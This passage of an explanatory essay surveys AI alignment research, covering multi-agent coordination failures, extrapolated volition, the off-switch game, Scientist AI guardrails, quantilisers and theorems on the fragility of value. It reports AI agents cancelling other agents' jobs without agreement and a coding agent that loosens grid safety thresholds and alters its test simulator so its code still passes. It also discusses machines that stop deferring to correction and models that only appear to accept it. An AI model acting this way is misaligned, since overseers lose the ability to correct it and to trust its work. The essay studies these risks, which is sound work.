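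In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget that was always too small for their AI jobs. In one scenario, four researchers had a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that language models process) and 92 jobs that needed 288 million. The score was the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64% and the team of separate agents 30%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32% and 12%.

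The teams failed partly because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on models from OpenAI and Alibaba instead interfered too much, cancelling or cutting back other agents' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, compared with about once every two runs for Sonnet 5 agents and never for Opus 5 agents. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so the group gained even though some agents' jobs were set back.

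In a simulated clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents failed in a way familiar from bureaucracies. The task was to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, and the facts that made each case urgent arrived over several calls. The teams booked the patient in time and found a new slot for the person displaced in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for the coordinator. In 80% of the cases where the team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get an appointment.

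*Worse Together* supports Critch's claim that the structure of a group can cause bad results even when no member has a bad goal. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect more clearly in a smaller experiment, in which nine agents with the same information had eight jobs to complete. Groups running a model called Sol completed 5.1 jobs on average when all nine agents had the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each had a different number. The overall proportion of agents choosing each option barely changed. Identical agents tended to make identical choices and get in one another's way, and the different numbers let them spread out.

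Neither study comes close to showing a loss of human control. These groups failed because they optimised poorly, while Christiano and Critch fear groups that optimise very well for the wrong thing. Paliskara and colleagues cite work closer to that fear, on simulated companies in which teams of AI agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned with human wishes. *Worse Together* also doesn't compare its groups with human teams, which have problems with missed appointments and budget disputes too.

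Most of the failures had simple remedies. Clinic agents running Opus 5 succeeded in 95% of cases when they were clearly told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what they heard from relatives, compared with 71% across all the clinic scenarios. In the budget setting, adding a team leader improved results at every team size. Paliskara and colleagues warn that when agents belonging to strangers meet on a shared platform, nobody may be in a position to appoint a leader or write the instructions. A single coordinator for everyone performed better in these tests, but it would also concentrate control in one system, and the harm that system could do would depend much more on whether its goals were right.

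## The case that powerful optimisers can be made friendly or limited

Two optimisers can have the same power and design, yet one can be friendly and the other unfriendly because they steer towards different things. Suppose two hospitals run copies of one scheduling program on identical computers. One copy ranks plans by how many patients are alive and well five years later, and the other ranks them by cost per patient. Both copies narrow the possible plans to an equally small fraction, and both find plans that no manager would have thought of. But the second may favour plans in which patients die early, because those patients cost less.

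Tests of capability can't show that a system is friendly. A friendly system needs a standard that gives enough weight to human good, and it has to keep following that standard as it learns or rewrites itself. Yudkowsky thinks building such a system is far harder than building an unfriendly optimiser. Designers who can't make a system friendly might still limit what it does, or how hard it searches, so that a bad standard does less damage.

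### Giving it the right goal

In the example of Fred and the two boxes, Fred chooses box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew it held the diamond. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence work out everybody's volition in the same way. *Coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, as far as their wishes would then agree.

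The third condition deals with wishes that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes can never justify killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition. The condition about growing up together accounts for how people change one another's minds, since a person who made every decision in complete isolation would turn out differently.

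The system would also have to estimate how reliable its own extrapolations are. It would need more certainty to do something for people than to prevent something. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't follow. That may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it is a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the system would call a programmer or shut down.

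The main attraction of extrapolated volition is that it allows for its designers' mistakes. If programmers install four great moral principles and one turns out to be wrong, they are stuck with it. Extrapolated volition is only a starting procedure, used partly to work out what procedure people would want instead. It might also give rival groups less to fight over. Yudkowsky imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist writing the same program. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They would do better to tell him to distrust his present opinions and extrapolate from everyone's wishes, and they could hardly reject that advice for themselves.

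The procedure produces a result only if people's extrapolated wishes agree enough. It takes into account how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubts that the calculation would reach a result, because a prediction of what people would want is a range of possible futures, and there may be no single volition that fits them all. The system is designed to decline to act in that case, but Hibbard points out that this would not stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by other means.

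The programmers would also have to settle some moral questions before the extrapolation began. An infant's own volition may include no wish to become a human adult, so a system that extrapolated each individual separately might turn infants into something very strange. Yudkowsky therefore starts from humanity as a whole and leaves it to decide later how much independence individuals should have. He admits that leaving this to humanity is itself a decision. The result would also be hard to check. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, so a judge's horror would not prove that the outcome was bad.

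The biggest gap is in the specification. The paper describes the step from Fred's brain to Fred's volition as "something complicated", and nobody has produced a version that a computer could run on real people. Hibbard also finds the paper inconsistent. It ridicules AI that learns from human smiles, because such an AI might make tiny smiley faces, but it relies on a system that can tell when people would scream. This criticism is only partly right. A superintelligence could easily tell a person from a drawing, but that doesn't help if drawings satisfy its goal. However, extrapolated volition has the same problem, and it is much harder to define than a smile. The theorems in the next section address how much harm a small error in the definition would do.

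### Keeping it unsure of the goal

Yudkowsky recognised early on that a self-improving machine with a fixed goal won't let anyone change it, since the original goal would then be achieved less fully. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a remedy in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that designers should build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, leave them uncertain about what those preferences are, and have them learn from what people do.

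Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues had already shown why such a machine might accept correction, using a model called the off-switch game. A robot is considering an action whose value to its owner, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner either approve it or switch the robot off. If the owner always chooses correctly, the expected values are:

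acting at once = E[U]

switching off = 0

letting the owner decide = E[max(U, 0)]

Letting the owner decide never has a lower expected value than acting at once or switching itself off, because the owner allows good actions and blocks bad ones. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Letting the owner decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot leaves the off switch alone. It does this without a rule telling it to obey or a full description of the owner's preferences.

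This result depends on the owner's judgement and on the robot's uncertainty. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, letting the owner decide is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than the 2 from acting once e exceeds 40%. If the robot has learned enough to be 99% sure that the action is worth 10, acting is worth 9.8 and letting the owner decide is worth 9.9 − 10e. The robot then does better by ignoring any owner who makes mistakes more than 1% of the time. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to let them correct it.

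That would be harmless if the machine had learned the right preferences, but it might have become confident in the wrong ones. Someone who loses a chess game usually wanted to win, so a machine that learns from behaviour also needs an account of how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a machine cannot separate a person's preferences from their errors using behaviour alone, and that favouring the simplest explanation does not fix this. Russell's approach is still an improvement on a fixed goal, because the machine has a reason to listen to people for a time, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will have learned the right preferences by the end of that time. A machine that serves many people also has to weigh their preferences against one another, so it faces the same disagreements that are a problem for extrapolated volition.

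### Having it only answer questions

An oracle avoids some of these problems because it only answers questions and leaves people to act. Supporters often say that it would need no goals, just as someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" doesn't seem to be pursuing one. Yudkowsky replied in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even this answer relies on a highly optimised brain, a highly optimised watch and the skill of turning one's head. A superintelligent oracle would have to pick good answers out of a vast number of possible ones, decide what to learn and improve its own code. Only a small fraction of the possible choices in each task would work, so answering well already takes powerful optimisation. An oracle with a badly chosen goal might fill the universe with tiny users asking easy questions.

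A rule forbidding the oracle to affect the world except through its answers doesn't work as stated. Its spinning hard drive slightly moves things outside the room, and tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. If every such effect counts as infinitely bad, so does every available action, and the machine has no basis for choosing among them. Yudkowsky accepts that somebody could build an oracle, but argues that getting it to answer questions as people meant them, and do nothing else, would require much of the work needed to make an AI friendly.

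The argument shows that an oracle needs powerful optimisation, but not that it needs preferences about the world. A weather model can be very accurate without having any preference about the weather. It is less clear whether this would hold for a system that can predict people's behaviour, including that they will read its answers.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has based a research programme on the difference between predicting and pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and gives the probabilities of answers, but pursues no goals. People could use it for research, for building safer AI, and as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other systems. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, divides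 agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (the actions available to a system). It proposes keeping the intelligence and restricting the other two.

Part of LawZero's method is to relabel the training data. Text from the internet records what people chose to say, often for their own purposes. A model that learns from a million pages saying the Earth is flat may repeat the claim. LawZero would label each page as a statement made by a particular source at a particular time, and leave the system to estimate whether the claim is true. The system would then learn from the million pages about people who believe the Earth is flat.

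The other main requirement is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. An election forecast can change the result, so a system rewarded for such effects might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The 2025 proposal was to ask about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence, but those forecasts would be less accurate for the real world, where people read and act on them. The newer design uses questions about how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate responses to such questions is still an open problem.

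Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal safety case. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm compared with staying silent, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. They call a predictor *dangerous* if its answers would raise the odds of that harm beyond a set limit even with this check in place. Their theorem is:

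chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R comes from sorting the predictors that random initialisation could produce into bands by how well they fit the training objective. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors within a band. So at most C × R of the trained predictors in each band are dangerous, and averaging over the bands gives the same limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, that chance would be at most one in a million.

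They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 crucial turns of conversation with each of them. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all 10,000 were independent, the chance of making them all would be 10^−20,000. But the theorem does not assume independence. If a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow harms, caused all the mistakes, the chance might be closer to one in 100.

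As for C, Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not directly favour dangerous predictors, because it never rewards effects on the world. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a finite C and does not supply its value. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that R is small. The argument resembles the counting arguments about scheming and also depends on what training favours, although its conclusion favours safety. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor.

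Critics doubt that such a system would be either safe or competitive. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* points out that a list of steps for curing cancer might include building an agent to do it. The essay also argues that data without experiments can't reveal what causes what, so a system that never acts would make a poor scientist. One commenter replied that a system could learn a lot about causes from how people describe them and from the fact that they generally come before their effects. The essay's author thought this would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist. In response to such concerns, LawZero proposes that people or separate, openly written software run the experiments, with the predictor checking each proposed action. The predictor would still have no goals, but the system as a whole would again include an agent.

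Bengio has recently put more emphasis on the guardrail. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that companies want agents with goals, and that in the short term a predictor without goals could improve the monitors they already use on agents they don't trust. This is probably the most practical use of the idea, because it doesn't require anyone to stop building agents. However, people would be relying on the predictor to recognise every dangerous plan the agents made.

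### Limiting how hard it optimises

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that pursues its goal less hard, to reduce the harm if that goal is flawed. For example, a program that maximises stock market profits might crash the market if nobody told it not to. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design, called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1) and picks one of those at random. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions a person might take.

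Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do, and the derivation is short. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of action a. The actions that the quantiliser keeps have a total probability of q, so it has to divide each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. It never picks the rest. For every action, then:

probability that the quantiliser picks a ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Now let each action have a hidden harm h(a), which is zero or more and which the utility function may leave out altogether. Multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all actions:

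expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ expected harm from ordinary actions ÷ q

Suppose q = 0.01 and the expected harm from ordinary actions is 0.001. The quantiliser's expected harm is then at most 0.001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.1. If h is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, a person acting normally would cause a catastrophe 0.1% of the time, and the quantiliser at most 10% of the time. It reaches 10% if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%, because those actions then make up a tenth of what it can pick. A maximiser has no comparable limit, since it causes a catastrophe every time if the top-ranked action is catastrophic.

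Quantilising also gets the most expected utility of any strategy that raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. It raises the probabilities of the highest-ranked actions by that full factor until they add up to 1. A quantiliser is unlikely to hand its work over to a maximiser, as long as people rarely do so.

A 10% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, so the bound is useful only if ordinary actions are very safe. At q = 0.01, keeping the quantiliser's expected harm to 0.001 would require ordinary actions with an expected harm of 0.00001. The bound also covers only a single choice. Ten independent choices, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe, carry a 65% chance of at least one catastrophe. A machine could treat a whole plan as one choice, but then people would need a trustworthy distribution over plans.

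The derivation also assumes that hidden effects are harmful or neutral, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harm in the average and so conceal it. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unseen benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unseen cost of 1,000, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless on average. If the utility function ranks the costly half higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 will choose only from that half and lose 1,000 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. A related essay, *When to use quantilization*, suggests that hidden effects of this kind are realistic for a fully general autonomous task, whose distant consequences nobody can trace.

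Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, giving each system a misleading score to pursue. One score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward when it was supposed to hop, and the optimiser learned to lean and fall over. Another rewarded pinball points, and the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Quantilisers did better than the optimisers at all three intended tasks. But only the hopping quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one for which the theory offers a guarantee.

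A language model could supply the ordinary actions, since it has learned from a huge amount of human writing. A developer could ask it for 100 plans and keep the one that scores best, which makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as before. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is inefficient, because it adds only log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of optimisation power for 100 times as much computation. A plan that solves an important problem in quantum chemistry may also be nearly as rare in human writing as a plan to take over the world, so a developer who selects hard enough to find the first may also find the second. A commenter answered that quantilisers are meant for tasks where the source of plans is safe and mild selection is enough. That is a fair defence, but it leaves out the tasks for which people would most want a superintelligence.

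A quantiliser's safety depends just as much on which actions count as ordinary as on q. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends results about power-seeking from perfect maximisers to other decision rules, including quantilisers that start with every option equally likely. Such a quantiliser loses its protection because it gives seizing a power station the same starting probability as sending an email.

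### Training good character

Developers of language models mostly try to train good conduct directly. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, describing the character it wants its models to have. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make weapons that could cause mass casualties, but Anthropic relies mainly on explaining values and on Claude's judgement. Claude uses the document to generate sample conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic trains later models on the results. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a ranking of authority, in which the company's rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those override users' instructions.

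This approach has a good answer to one of Yudkowsky's early objections. In the 2004 paper he argued that ten commandments for an AI would fail because human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI would disregard everything that wasn't on the list. He added that people who propose such lists imagine a human student, who already shares the rest of our psychology. Although a language model isn't human, it has read an enormous amount about what people care about, so a short text can refer to kindness or honesty without defining either, and the model will usually interpret the words as people do.

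However, a system can interpret kindness correctly without being kind. Bengio and colleagues object that a system trained to imitate people may pick up human drives, including self-preservation, along with human decency. Training on people's approval then rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them, which can teach a model to please people instead of being honest. In an earlier paper, they also argue that ordinary human moral flaws could be very dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. A decent character that is safe in a coworker might not be safe in a system that runs as a million copies.

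Anthropic's constitution says that training may go wrong and that a model could have bad values without knowing it. For now, it therefore asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgement. This resembles Russell's proposal, except that people's authority to correct the model does not depend on the model being uncertain about their preferences. The precaution is sensible because it would let people fix an honest mistake about ethics. But developers instil this deference with the same methods they use to instil the values it is meant to back up. If training produced a model that only appeared to be kind, the model might only appear to accept correction as well. Developers would need evidence from outside the training process to tell the difference.

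## Whether a slightly wrong objective loses most of what people value

None of the methods in the previous section reliably gives a powerful optimiser exactly the right goal, so the danger depends largely on how much harm a small error would do. If an optimiser with nearly the right goal would produce a nearly ideal world, unfriendliness should be rare and mild. But if a small error would destroy almost everything people value, then almost any error would make a powerful optimiser unfriendly, even if its developers meant well.

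### Yudkowsky's example of boredom

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, meaning that it has several components and a future optimised for all but one of them could be worth almost nothing. His main example is boredom, the dislike of repetition. An optimiser with every human value except this one might find the best possible moment and replay it until the end of time. If the missing component were contact with reality, people might feel that they were making a discovery or falling in love without doing either. If it were consciousness, machines might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

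One objection is that any successful mind would get bored, because a mind that never tries anything new misses opportunities. Parrots and dogs, which have to learn a lot during their lives, suffer from boredom, while spiders apparently do not. Competition might therefore keep favouring minds that seek novelty. Yudkowsky answers that an efficient optimiser explores only while exploring is likely to turn up something better, then repeats the best option it has found. People want novelty for its own sake, a quirk of how they evolved. Competition could preserve curiosity as a tool, but an optimiser with no rivals left would have no further use for it.

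Yudkowsky did not say that every omission would be fatal. But as Carlsmith pointed out in 2024, Yudkowsky has sometimes made a stronger claim about small errors. He suggested that if an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took up 1,000 bytes, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly once somebody began to alter the definition. This claim matters more for AI developers, who are less likely to forget boredom altogether than to get many things slightly wrong.

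### Grace's example of faces

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, thinks the boredom example shows very little about small errors. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares leaving out boredom to leaving the nose off a face. A face without a nose doesn't look human, so one could call faces fragile too, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before deep learning showed how well machines can learn from examples.

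Grace also points out that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection happened to go. An AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than a future run by other people. So even if developers can't get an AI's values exactly right, we still need to know how close training can get and how close is close enough. Grace makes an exception for the possibility that training accidentally produces a schemer, whose real values could be nowhere near the intended ones.

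The usual reply is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for the highest score. If someone searched all possible images for the one that a face detector rated most face-like, that image might not look human at all. A system searching for the world that best matched its learned idea of human value might go wrong in the same way. However, real agents may not search like this. Someone who wants a happy relationship doesn't look for whatever would most strongly trigger their concept of one. The generated faces Grace describes are good evidence that learned concepts work for ordinary choices, but they don't show that the same concepts would still work in a search through every possibility.

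### What hard optimisation does to a proxy

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Carlsmith thinks one version, *extremal Goodhart*, is the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility. A proxy objective may rise and fall with true value over a familiar range of outcomes, but hard optimisation searches a much larger range, where the two may be unrelated. If so, the outcome with the highest proxy score will on average be no better than one picked at random from that range. That would be terrible, since most arrangements of matter contain nothing that people care about.

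A small example shows how the correlation can break down. Suppose a town has 10 units of resources to divide between food, x, and medicine, y. The true value of a division is the square root of xy, because each is of little use without the other. An optimiser's proxy objective is to maximise food alone.

| Food (x) | Medicine (y) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
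| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Up to 5 units of food, every increase in the proxy also increases true value, so anyone testing the optimiser in that range would be pleased with the results. Beyond 5 units, further increases reduce true value, and at 10 units none is left.

The proxy in the table leaves out medicine entirely, which is the kind of error Yudkowsky describes. The kind Grace describes would be a proxy that includes both goods but weights them slightly wrongly. For example, suppose the proxy is x^0.6 × y^0.4, where the correct weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The optimiser then chooses 6 units of food and 4 of medicine, for a true value of about 4.9, a loss of only 2%. But suppose the proxy is 0.51x + 0.49y, which also overweights food a little. Each unit of food now scores slightly more than a unit of medicine, so the optimiser spends all 10 units on food and true value falls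 to zero. The results differ because the first proxy multiplies the two goods, which preserves the fact that people need both, whereas the second adds them, so food can replace medicine. We therefore can't judge whether a proxy is close enough from its weights alone.

Carlsmith says that the extremal Goodhart argument is not airtight and may prove too much. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They agree about most everyday questions, but taken to extremes, the first view favours a universe full of bliss and the second an empty one. Some of Carlsmith's friends also see nothing wrong with repeating a perfect moment for ever. If every difference in values is ruinous under hard optimisation, most people are unfriendly optimisers relative to one another, and someone whose values change slightly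 after reading a book may be one relative to their earlier self.

Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and expects that many people's ideal futures would be good by other people's standards. If that is right, some differences in values don't ruin the outcome even under hard optimisation, and some AI systems' values might differ from people's by no more than that. But this judgement is untested, because no person has ever been able to rearrange the whole world to suit a single consistent goal.

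### A theorem about missing attributes

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about the kind of error Yudkowsky described. In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, such as the amounts of food and medicine, each with a minimum. People's utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The proxy objective rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one.

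An agent that fully optimises such a proxy will drive every omitted attribute down to its minimum, because any resources still supporting that attribute could raise the proxy score instead. Suppose that making any one attribute bad enough would pull total utility below any given level, whatever the agent did with the freed resources. Then every proxy that omits an attribute leads to arbitrarily low utility, provided the attribute's minimum is low enough.

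This conclusion depends heavily on the further condition. Suppose the true value of the town's resources were x + 2√y. The best division would then be 9 units of food and 1 of medicine, worth 11. Maximising food alone would still drive medicine to zero, but the result would be worth 10, a loss of about 9%. So an omission is disastrous only if nothing the optimiser produces can make up for what is missing. Boredom, contact with reality and consciousness suit Yudkowsky's argument because many people feel that nothing could replace them.

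The theorem does not cover the case Grace expects, in which trained systems include every component in roughly the right form. In a 2026 review, Neth similarly criticised the model for covering only proxies that omit something, and said it should also cover simplified proxies that include everything.

### How small an error can be ruinous

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, take up that challenge. They imagine researchers who compare an AI's value function, its rating of every possible state of the world, with the true human value function. If the two are similar enough, the researchers deploy the AI to optimise the world. As the AI's optimising power grows without limit, the probability that the world ends up in the states it rates highest approaches 1. They call the AI's value function *catastrophic* if, in that limit, human value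 always falls to the lowest possible level. They also define degrees of catastrophe, in which human value always ends up at or below a chosen level, η.

In their simplest model, there are finitely many states, each with a value between 0 and 1, and an AI passes the test if its values differ from people's on no more than a set share of states. If people consider no state perfect, an AI with catastrophic values can pass whenever the test allows even one disagreement. Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning and crashing. An AI that agrees on the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1 matches people's values on 75% of the states, yet it will crash the trains. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings,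 so a safe test would have to rule out an error rate of about one in a million.

The problem is easier if people consider several states perfect. Suppose they consider 9 out of 100 states perfect and the rest have a range of values. A catastrophic value function then has to be wrong about all 9, as well as about the state it wrongly ranks top, so it can pass only if the test allows errors on at least 10% of states. With fewer errors, it might still rate the worst state equal to the perfect ones, and the result would then depend on which of these top-rated states the optimiser happened to choose.

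The most striking theorem covers a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test allows small differences everywhere and large differences on a small share of states. Cross and colleagues prove that however strict the test is, some catastrophic value function passes it. They construct one by copying the human value function and adding a very narrow spike at the worst state, which then gets the top rating, so a sufficiently powerful optimiser would steer towards it. A test is less likely to sample a narrower spike. If the spike took up a billionth of all states, for example, a million random checks would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

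The proof works because the test limits how common large errors are but not how large they can be. Suppose that developers could guarantee that the AI's rating of every state was within ε of its true value. Optimising the AI's ratings could then cost at most 2ε:

true value of the AI's favourite state ≥ AI's rating of it − ε ≥ AI's rating of the truly best state − ε ≥ best possible value − 2ε

If values run from 0 to 1 and the AI's objective is wrong by at most ε = 0.05 in every state of the world, the AI would achieve a value within 0.1 of the best possible. But a large error in only a few states can be ruinous, so Grace and Yudkowsky could each be right about what they call a small error. Nobody can check every state, and average accuracy on a sample doesn't rule out large errors in a few of them.

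In the last of the three models, the AI's value function includes every attribute that people care about and always rises when any of them rises. It can differ from human values only in how it trades the attributes off. Cross and colleagues consider the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They prove that such an AI can reduce human value to some level η or below if and only if people value some state on the frontier at η or less. In their example, a restaurant AI has the goals of serving more meals and satisfying customers. On a fixed budget, one frontier state has the most meals possible and no satisfied customers, and the AI would choose that state under some trade-off between the two goals. If people would be reasonably happy anywhere on the frontier, though, no error about trade-offs can be ruinous. The worst possible outcome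 can occur only if the set of possible states has an odd shape, which Cross and colleagues do not consider natural.

These are existence theorems, so they don't establish how likely training is to produce a ruinous value function. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the spike in their proof is not particularly natural. They expect most natural value functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. As with the counting arguments about scheming, the probability depends on what training favours.

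### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much developers would have to tell an AI about their preferences to make it safe. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on the outcomes an AI brings about. These objectives are attractive because a developer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

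Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer outages, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes make a huge blackout much more likely. An incompetent agent would have been safer, because nobody would have accepted its code. Developers could fix this flaw in the objective after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

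The theorem assumes that developers fix the objective before the agent learns about its surroundings, and that the agent then finds the best possible way to pursue it. The agent can't reach every outcome, and the developers don't know in advance which ones it will be able to reach. The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The result is a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain about people's true preferences:

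bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ highest attainability of any outcome) × D

D measures how much better the agent must perform than one pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If a share s of outcomes is safe and the agent must reach a safe one with probability v, then:

D = v × log₂(v ÷ s) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v) ÷ (1 − s))

Multiplying is necessary because developers need a contingency plan. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective must in effect identify safe outcomes for a million different situations. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the agent must reach a safe outcome half the time. D is then about 4 bits, so the objective needs at least 4 million bits of information, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs take up. If each outcome's chance of being attainable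 were one in 10^15, the minimum would be about 500 terabytes.

Marklund and colleagues think the number of bits needed in practice is prohibitive. Describing a single outcome for the coding agent, including all its future inputs and logs, might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome. That takes far fewer bits than describing one in full unless nearly every detail matters, and people don't care about most of what is in a log file.

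The theorem's most important assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about whether the next one is. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes and gives every outcome in a group the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. But values in different groups are still independent, whereas an AI that has learned from human writing can apply "people need electricity" to new cities and situations. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against specifying an objective by listing good outcomes, but much weaker evidence against having an AI learn general values.

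The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information an objective contains, some objective with that much information, optimised to some limited degree, does better than no information at all. The agent gets a penalty for straying from a harmless default policy, so it pursues the objective only mildly. A quantiliser limits optimisation for the same reason. In the food example, this would mean stopping near 5 units. The proof shows that a good stopping point exists, but not how developers could find it or how much they would gain.

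### Separating a poor result from a catastrophe

Whether a near miss "loses most of what people value" also depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible future is worth 1,000 and the future without any AI is worth 1. An AI that produced a future worth 10 would lose 99% of the possible value but leave people ten times better off than they would be without it. A theorem about only the shortfall from the best result therefore doesn't show whether an AI would leave people better or worse off.

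Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a paper from November, address this problem with two reference points. *Baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI. Anything below it is harmful, although a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. *Orthogonal value* is the expected value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, they generate that future from the probability distribution with the shortest possible computer program, subject to the condition that it is independent of what people value. The degree of catastrophe is the share of the distance between the two points that the AI has undone:

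degree = (baseline value − value achieved) ÷ (baseline value − orthogonal value)

In a toy world, the state is a position on a 48-by-48 grid with one best and one worst location. People have already moved the state close to the best location and will keep moving it closer. With the paper's settings, baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from past improvements and 3.7 from expected future ones. Orthogonal value is zero, because an unrelated position is as likely to be near the worst location as near the best. An AI that achieved a value of 5.85 would have a degree of 0.25, because it would have undone a quarter of the benefit.

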